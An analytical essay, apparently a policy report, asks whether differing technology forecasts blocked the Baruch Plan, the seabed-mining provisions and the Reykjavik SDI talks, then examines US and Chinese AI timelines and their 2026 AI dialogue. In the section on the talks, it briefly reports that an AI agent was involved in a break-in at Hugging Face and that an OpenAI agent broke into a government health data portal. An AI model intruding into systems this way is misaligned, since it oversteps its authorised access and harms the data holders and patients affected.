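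Distrust explains the failure of the Baruch Plan better than different expectations do. Both sides could see that whoever moved first would be exposed if the other stopped halfway. The dispute over the veto made matters worse, although the veto mattered less than Baruch thought. Henry Wallace, then secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act anyway, including by going to war. Time reported that delegates in New York privately called the demand to give up the veto "unrealistic". The wider quarrel over Europe also contributed. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the United States saw Soviet troops there as a threat while its own forces were going home, and would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls.

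Inspection was hard but perhaps not the decisive obstacle. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files which show that a Soviet scientific adviser complained in October 1946 that his side seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would have kept its veto. He may not have been serious about it, since he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up a bomb of his own.

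On 30 December 1946, the United Nations commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan failed for enough reasons that removing any one of them would not have saved it. By the middle of 1946, they write, the American government had given up hope of international control, and both it and the Soviets were negotiating for propaganda purposes.

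The strongest evidence that different forecasts did not block agreement comes from 1949. The Soviet atomic test that year settled the argument over whether the Soviets would need four years or twenty to build a bomb, but the two governments still did not agree to international control. The Americans built a hydrogen bomb instead, and the Soviets followed.

The forecasts could still have delayed the two governments. Stimson wanted to approach Moscow quickly because he thought that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would drive the Soviets to build their own. Someone who expected 20 years of monopoly had less reason to hurry. Even by that forecast, some urgency was justified. If 20 years was the median and the yearly chance was constant, the chance of a Soviet bomb within four years was about 13%.

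### Dividing the profits of the deep seabed

In the 1970s many governments and companies expected to mine the deep seabed soon, a forecast that turned out to be much too early. They were interested in manganese nodules, lumps of rock on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. An article in the Saturday Evening Post in March 1974 described a "great ocean mining race" for $200 billion beneath the sea. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law that let companies explore for nodules but barred commercial mining until 1988, which suggests Congress thought someone might otherwise begin sooner.

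The nodules lie mostly beyond any country's jurisdiction. Developing countries argued that they belonged to all mankind and that miners should share the proceeds. Rich countries with mining companies wanted secure access on terms that would attract investors. The rules for mining the nodules became Part XI of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the International Seabed Authority (2022) calls the longest part of the convention and the hardest to negotiate.

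Delegates had to decide what companies would pay without knowing what a mine would cost or earn. India wanted a large fee in advance, and the United States wanted none. *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury's handbook on negotiation, gives India's figure as $60 million for each site, due five years before the mine would earn anything. For a company that needs a 15% annual return, that is equivalent to paying $121 million when income begins.

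A computer model built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped the talks. It calculated a mine's profits from its costs, metal prices and payments to the international authority. According to LitCharts' summary of *Getting to Yes*, both sides compromised after studying the model. The Indian delegate saw that his fee would probably prevent mining, and the Americans saw that a mine could afford some payment. The handbook uses the story to teach the value of objective standards, so its version may be tidier than the talks were. But the chairman of the financial negotiations, Tommy Koh of Singapore, and the head of the American delegation, Elliot Richardson, later joined the model's chief author in writing an account of how delegates used it.

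The model calculated how a given fee would affect a mine at a given nickel price, but it did not forecast when mining would start or what nickel would cost in 1990. Delegates who disagreed about the future could therefore agree about the effect of a proposal, which was enough for them to write terms that varied with the result.

In *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984), Sebenius argues that the parties' different expectations and attitudes to risk made agreement possible. In an invented example, a mine will earn a profit of either 1,000 or 100. The mining company puts the chance of the high profit at 20%, while the developing countries put it at 80%. They agree that the company will pay half of a high profit but only a tenth of a low one, because the company thinks it will probably pay 10 and the countries think they will probably receive 500.

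Company's expected payment: 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 10 = 108

Developing countries' expected income: 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 10 = 402

The company expects a profit of 280 before the payment and 172 after it. A fixed fee that the developing countries valued as much as this payment would be 402, more than the company's whole expected profit. As with the bet over the cake, each side gives up more in the case it thinks unlikely.

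The 1982 convention used the same principle. A company could pay 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that, regardless of its profits. Or it could pay 2% and later 4%, plus a share of its net proceeds that started at 35% and rose to 70% for a very profitable mine in its later years. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that Sebenius, in his study of these arrangements, considers differences in both probability assessments and risk aversion.

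The United States then refused the whole treaty. Delegates had a draft by 1980 (Kikugawa 2009), but Ronald Reagan took office the next year and ordered a review. In April 1982, 130 states voted for the convention and four, including the United States, voted against it. Reagan objected to limits on production, rules that would make companies share technology, and a procedure that could change the treaty without American consent.

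This happened because a new government valued the same terms differently, not because of a new forecast of mining costs. The government also found having no deal attractive, because it believed that American companies could legally mine the seabed without the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* still defends that position. The paper is advocacy, but it shows how a state can see an alternative to a deal where other states see a breach of the law. Mining without the treaty was worth most to a government that expected companies to begin soon.

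Commercial seabed mining did not begin. Metal prices fell, and by the early 1990s few people expected it in the near future. In July 1994, governments adopted an agreement that dropped most of what Reagan had objected to. It ended the compulsory transfer of technology and the ceilings on production, guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the seabed authority's council, and replaced the detailed schedule of payments with general principles.

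These concessions were easier to make because both sides had come to expect mining to start later. At a discount rate of 5%, income that arrives in five years is worth more than three times as much today as the same income arriving in thirty. The developing countries were giving up a claim on money they no longer expected soon, and the Americans had less to gain from mining alone. Six years later, Braeuninger and Koenig still expected little from the seabed, so they counted only producers on land when they worked out which mineral exporters would have votes in the authority.

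Other changes also helped bring about the 1994 agreement. The Cold War had ended, and many developing countries had turned towards markets, a change the agreement mentions. The convention was also due to come into force in November 1994, and without new terms it would have done so with few of the rich countries that were supposed to pay for its institutions. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate did not approve it, and by then forecasts of mining were clearly not the obstacle.

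### Ten years in the laboratory

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, nearly agreed to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years. They failed over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, with some of its weapons in space. Neither country had this technology, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited such defences.

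When Reagan announced the missile shield programme in 1983, he said the task might not be finished before the end of the century and would probably take decades. Many American scientists were more doubtful. A panel of the American Physical Society reported in 1987 that even under the best conditions, researchers would need a decade or more to find out whether lasers and particle beams could work as a shield. Several leading Soviet scientists who had also studied the question told their government that it could defeat a shield with decoys and extra missiles for much less than the shield would cost.

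Each side knew a good deal about the other's view, since Reagan made speeches about SDI and Soviet scientists published criticisms of it. This was closer to open disagreement than the argument about the Soviet bomb had been.

According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Gorbachev arrived with an offer to halve strategic weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, both countries would promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years, and would test strategic defences only in the laboratory during that time. Reagan called the proposals "very encouraging", as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records, but objected to the limit on tests.

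By the last session, Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on a ten-year period. The final American text, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, would have committed both sides to stay in the treaty for that decade while they continued the "research, development, and testing" it permitted. In the American record published by the U.S. Department of State, Reagan said he had given more than Gorbachev asked for, since the treaty's six months' notice for withdrawal would make it ten and a half years. Gorbachev replied that he was not trying to bury SDI, but all work on it should stay in the laboratory until the ten years were over.

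Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that neither side would deploy a shield before 1996, and Reagan's own public forecast implied that he would have none to deploy by then. Gorbachev also wanted to confine research to the laboratory for ten years. How much this would delay a shield depended on when researchers would be ready to test outside the laboratory. Suppose a shield needs ten years of outside tests after the laboratory work is done. If the laboratory work would take two years, Gorbachev's condition would delay the shield from year 12 to year 20. If the laboratory work would take ten years anyway, the condition would not delay it.

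An American who shared the scientists' doubts would therefore have given up little by accepting the condition. But Secretary of State George Shultz said that such limits would keep the programme from going ahead "at all forcefully", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. Reagan wrote in his diary that Gorbachev wanted language that would have "killed SDI". He may also have feared that Congress would stop paying for a programme that could not show results, which would make the condition a serious concession even if the technology was far away.

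Gorbachev, too, would have lost little by letting Reagan test a shield if he had been sure it would fail. His refusal suggests that he gave it some chance of working or feared something else. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media describes a Soviet worry that successful tests could lead to offensive weapons in space. Klein reports in an article for the History Channel that Gorbachev later wrote that he could not accept an arms race in space while the two countries eliminated weapons on Earth. Reagan therefore hoped the tests would lead to a shield, while Gorbachev feared they would produce weapons even if the shield never worked.

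One rival explanation is that the two governments read the ABM Treaty differently. In 1985 the Reagan administration had adopted a reading that allowed tests of new kinds of defence in space, which the Soviets rejected. Even if both leaders had signed the phrase about testing "permitted by the ABM Treaty", their governments would therefore have understood it differently. Distrust also mattered. Reagan offered to share the finished shield, but Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not share equipment for dairies. Verification explains less here than it did in 1946, because both leaders accepted inspections on each other's territory.

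On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would no longer make a deal on intermediate-range missiles depend on an agreement about SDI. In December he and Reagan, who still disagreed about missile defence, signed a treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, with detailed inspections.

No test between October and February had shown whether SDI would work, but people Gorbachev listened to had been arguing that it mattered less than he thought. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had let return from internal exile in December, told a public forum in Moscow in mid-February that a shield could never stop an attack by a well-armed opponent. He said the Soviet Union should stop making every other agreement wait for one on SDI, and predicted that the American programme would fade once it did. Gorbachev announced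 the change two weeks later. Sakharov's influence is hard to judge, because Gorbachev had other reasons. He wanted to spend less on arms and to remove the American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Congress was becoming less willing to fund SDI.

### Where beliefs mattered, and what changed them

The atomic talks would almost certainly have failed even if the two governments had shared a forecast. They had the same facts after August 1949, and it made no difference. At Reykjavik, the outcome would have depended on which forecast the leaders shared. If both had been sure that SDI would fail, Gorbachev could have let Reagan test it and they might have signed. If both had expected it to work by 1996, Reagan would have been keener to test it and Gorbachev keener to stop him. In the seabed talks, different forecasts helped delegates agree on payments,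 and a change of government broke the deal.

Beliefs about the technology mattered most at Reykjavik, because most other terms were nearly settled, both sides had accepted inspection, and the value of the last disputed condition depended almost entirely on what each leader expected tests to produce. In 1946 the parties disagreed so much about who should disarm first that a better forecast could have closed only a small part of the gap. Distrust also did more damage in 1946 because one side already had the weapon, so a broken promise would have been dangerous at once, whereas nobody had a missile shield in 1986 or a working seabed mining operation in 1982.

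Evidence about the technology changed forecasts much more easily than policies. The Soviet test corrected every American forecast and led the United States to build a larger bomb. On the seabed, years without mining lowered the value of what was in dispute until concessions became easy, but that took more than a decade, too long for anyone who wanted to start mining in 1988. Policies changed faster when people were shown what their own demands would do. The MIT model showed India that its fee could leave it with no mines to tax, and Sakharov argued that Moscow was holding up agreements it wanted in order to stop a programme it could defeat cheaply. India and the United States did not have to agree on when the technology would arrive in the 1970s, and neither did the two leaders in 1987.

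## Do the United States and China hold different timelines?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced a date by which it expects transformative AI. Neither knows what the other expects, so they can't openly disagree about timelines, but they may still expect very different dates. In a popular account of their rivalry, Washington is racing to build AGI while Beijing concentrates on applying AI in its economy. If that account is right, the United States would correspond to State A and China to State B.

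### What Washington expects

Some people close to American policy expect very powerful AI soon. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. On 22 November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development that "can't wait until 2027".

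The White House's timeline is harder to determine. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. A month earlier, the administration had released an AI plan called "Winning the Race", which implies competition with a rival but gives no date. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that they mainly address cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, national security, military uses and malicious use. Officials could worry about all of these without expecting transformative AI soon.

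In September 2026 Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

His refusal would fit either a short or a long timeline. A leader who expects to win soon has the most to lose by stopping, but in the earlier examples, a state that hoped to win refused a five-year pause whether its median timeline was 3 years or 30. In either case, it could have said that it was protecting its lead.

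### What Beijing expects

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University compares the two countries' approaches to AI in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection published by Tsinghua University. Lu describes the American approach as a "model-centric path", in which the United States treats AGI as the ultimate goal, concentrates resources on better models and relies on a few large companies to build them. In Lu's account, China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state builds computing networks, opens up settings where AI can be used and coordinates ministries so that AI spreads through the economy. A 2017 national plan laid the foundation for this approach, and in January 2026 the government issued measures to spread AI in manufacturing.

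Lu writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. That may be true of the plans he discusses, but in April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and a month later Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI like that behind today's chatbots. Some of the apparent contrast between the two countries may therefore come from translation.

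Chinese companies are more direct. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua, notes that the heads of two leading developers, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, have recently discussed AGI in public. Both emphasised long-term development and safety testing. The government is also paying more attention to safety. In July 2026 Xi devoted one of the four parts of a speech in Shanghai to safety, calling for early-warning and emergency systems and for AI that is "always under human control". He may have meant today's AI or something much more powerful.

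Lu considers the timing of AGI unpredictable. An official who agreed with him would not necessarily have a long timeline, and might give substantial probability both to the next five years and to dates after 2050. That official would then see a much higher chance of early arrival than State B's one in nine.

### Does Washington race while Beijing adopts?

Lu's comparison usefully describes what each government encourages, but it doesn't show when either expects AGI. He attributes no date to either government and treats both paths as reasonable ways to pursue a highly uncertain technology.

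China has reasons to emphasise adoption even if it expects AGI soon. American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, so it may think it has a better chance of winning a contest to spread AI through factories. A government whose median forecast is AGI in three years would also want its economy to benefit from AI in the meantime.

Chinese developers are also competing at the frontier. According to Xiao, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, Silicon Valley was shocked at how close it came to the best American models. People in Washington argued about whether Chinese firms had copied capabilities from American models, and Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested sanctions.

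The American government promotes adoption too. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which applies frontier models to research on energy, materials, climate and the life sciences. Much of the American race to AGI is between companies, and their spending mainly reflects what their executives and investors expect. The companies could also hope to profit from ordinary AI for decades, so even a huge data centre doesn't prove that its owner expects AGI soon.

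The popular account also tends to mix up three beliefs: when AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be and who will win. Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead is about winning. Trump's description of superintelligence as "almost completely good" and Xi's call for human control are about danger. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. His view is about who China thinks could win, and China could believe it can catch up without expecting a long race.

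If Trump expects AI to be mostly harmless and the United States to win, a shorter timeline would probably make him less willing to pause.

The popular account is therefore partly right. More people around the American government seem to say publicly that AGI is only a few years away, while Chinese national policy puts more weight on using AI. This is some evidence that Chinese officials typically have later median estimates for AGI, but it is far too weak to show a gap as wide as 3 years versus 30.

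### Why a government might misstate its timeline

Even if both governments announced dates, each would have reason to doubt the other's. As in the earlier bargaining example, a state that fears AI and expects it soon gets better terms by hiding its urgency. A state that might be compensated for accepting limits can ask for more if it seems not to need those limits itself.

Suppose State B's real median is 10 years but it claims 30. State A's is still 3, but it claims 12. With the usual stake and yearly cost, a five-year pause then has these values:

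| | Real median | Real value | Claimed median | Claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 3 years | +48.5 | 12 years | +5.1 |
| State B | 10 years | +9.3 | 30 years | −9.1 |

Both states would gain from the pause even without a payment. But if both bluff and each believes the other, State A seems able to pay at most 5.1 and State B seems to need at least 9.1, so they could reject a deal worth a combined 57.8 points to them. If only one had bluffed, some terms would still have suited both.

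States and officials have other reasons to misstate a timeline, and these bias their estimates in different directions. A state that expects to win soon may say that AI is far off so that its rival does not hurry. A ministry may predict an early date to get a bigger budget, which may be why the US Air Force predicted an early Soviet bomb. An official who fears AI may exaggerate how close it is in order to build support for a treaty. An observer therefore can't correct for the bias by adding or subtracting a few years.

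As of early September 2026, according to Xiao, Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for its AI talks with Washington. This silence is also hard to interpret, because Beijing might have been waiting for a better offer, its ministries might have disagreed, or it might not have cared much. Xiao thinks the silence worked against China because it left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

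### What costly actions reveal

An action is better evidence of a government's timeline than a speech if a government with a different timeline would lose a lot by doing the same. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to have a short timeline or a long one. If 80% of governments with long timelines would claim to be indifferent to AI limits, and 70% of those with short timelines would too, hearing this claim raises the chance of a long timeline only from 50% to 53%. But if 60% of those with long timelines would turn down the best chips they could buy, and only 15% of those with short timelines would, seeing a government turn them down raises the chance from 50% to 80%.

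China seems to be doing something like this. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese customers can buy with a licence. Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that they had ordered few while China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government sure that the race would end in three years would have a strong reason to buy the chips.

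But a government might also refuse American chips because it feared that Washington would cut off the supply later. Chinese users have looked for foreign computing power from other sources. The think tank IFP had forecast that by the end of 2027, China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

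American chip policy should also depend on timelines. Suppose withholding chips gains the United States 10 points if the race ends within five years, because China will not have had time to replace them, but loses it 5 points if the race lasts longer, because China builds a rival industry.

With State A's timeline: 0.685 × 10 − 0.315 × 5 = +5.3

With State B's timeline: 0.109 × 10 − 0.891 × 5 = −3.4

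The Trump administration has withheld some chips from China, as State A would, and allowed sales of others, as State B would. It licenses sales of the H200, but on 16 November it tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers use through data centres abroad. Four days later Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and could accept it getting none, but that without American chips China would make its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

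Politics may explain the tighter rules better than timelines do. The rules came after the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and spying allegations about an associate of Nvidia's chief executive, both of which strengthened critics of chip sales.

China responded mildly. It warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its own export curbs on minerals used to make chips and military equipment. If Xi had thought that computing power over the next two years would decide the race, he would have had a strong reason to retaliate immediately. His restraint is some evidence of a longer timeline. But he also wants stable relations with the United States before a party congress in 2027, and retaliation could have ended a trade truce that China values.

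Another sign is that Chinese companies publish the weights of models as capable as Kimi K3, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. A government that expected the next model to be decisive, and hoped to own it, would probably stop this. But a country that is behind might also give models away to weaken the leading country's AI business.

Stronger evidence would be a sacrifice that made sense only if a government held a particular timeline. For example, it would be hard to explain why a government moved most of its computing power from paying customers to safety research, or let foreign inspectors into its best laboratories, unless it thought the danger was close. Neither the United States nor China has done anything like this.

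### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold another for more than two years. Interest revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview. In May, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. The break-in at Hugging Face in July gave both countries another reason to talk. Xiao notes that a Chinese model made by Z.ai helped contain the American agent involved.

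Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first talks in the United States in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Both men also lead their countries' trade negotiations, and the AI discussion took place during a round of them, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports.

When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Their announcements were worded nearly identically, except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the risks and benefits of SI, with the next exchange due by November. China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" to discuss the risks and benefits of AI. Both texts appear in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*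 (2026).

Trump decided that "artificial intelligence" was a poor name, replaced it with "super intelligence", and wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the two governments were not arguing about whether superintelligence in Bostrom's sense was near. His usage would still cause trouble if they ever compared timelines, because an American date for "super intelligence" could mean almost anything.

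On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue the dialogue, and stressed the central role of the United Nations (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next meeting to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in control of them.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The American government has not explained whether a person would have to approve each attack or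 only the operation as a whole, and neither side has said how anyone would check compliance.

Trump then announced that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails" because superintelligence might be "too super". This was a clear change of tone from September, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them.

UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue. It is unclear whether the round took place or what it produced.

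### Why the agenda stayed small

An incident channel is useful to both countries whatever their timelines, because AI incidents are already happening. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. If one country's AI agent accidentally shut down a hospital in the other, a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Governments with very different timelines might choose such a modest measure because it lets them avoid discussing those timelines. But governments with the same timeline might choose it too, so the choice is weak evidence of whether their timelines differ.

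There is little sign that different timelines kept the agenda small. If they had, one side would probably have proposed a pause or a cap and the other would have refused because AI was too far away, but neither government is known to have made such a proposal. Trump publicly resisted guardrails in September to protect American leadership, even though the United States supposedly has the shorter timeline.

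Distrust and rivalry explain the small agenda more simply. McGuire said the September summit might already have achieved close to the most the relationship could bear. Xiao describes a cycle in which American sanctions and security reviews draw Chinese accusations of hegemony, and suggests that Washington avoid new restrictions just before each round of talks. The November chip rules came three days before Trump and Xi met.

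The United States and China also face practical obstacles. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, both governments would need to make their AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other. Xiao adds that most of the expertise on frontier AI is in companies and universities, while the authority to act on it is in government. Even two governments that expected AGI in three years would have to solve these problems before they could do much more.

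Timelines may still affect the talks indirectly. If Chinese leaders think they have decades, they can wait for their chip industry to catch up before discussing limits. If American leaders expect to win soon, they have little reason to trade away their lead. But American leaders could be just as reluctant if they expected a long timeline, and Chinese leaders could be just as patient because they distrust American offers.

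The dialogue could make timelines clearer. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that its most realistic goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks of advanced AI. The governments could start by defining the event that worries them and roughly estimating the chance that it happens within five years. Either could distort its estimate to improve its bargaining position, so the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described may be more useful than an exchange of forecasts. If both governments accept a test before they know how the next models will do on it, neither can easily dismiss the result.
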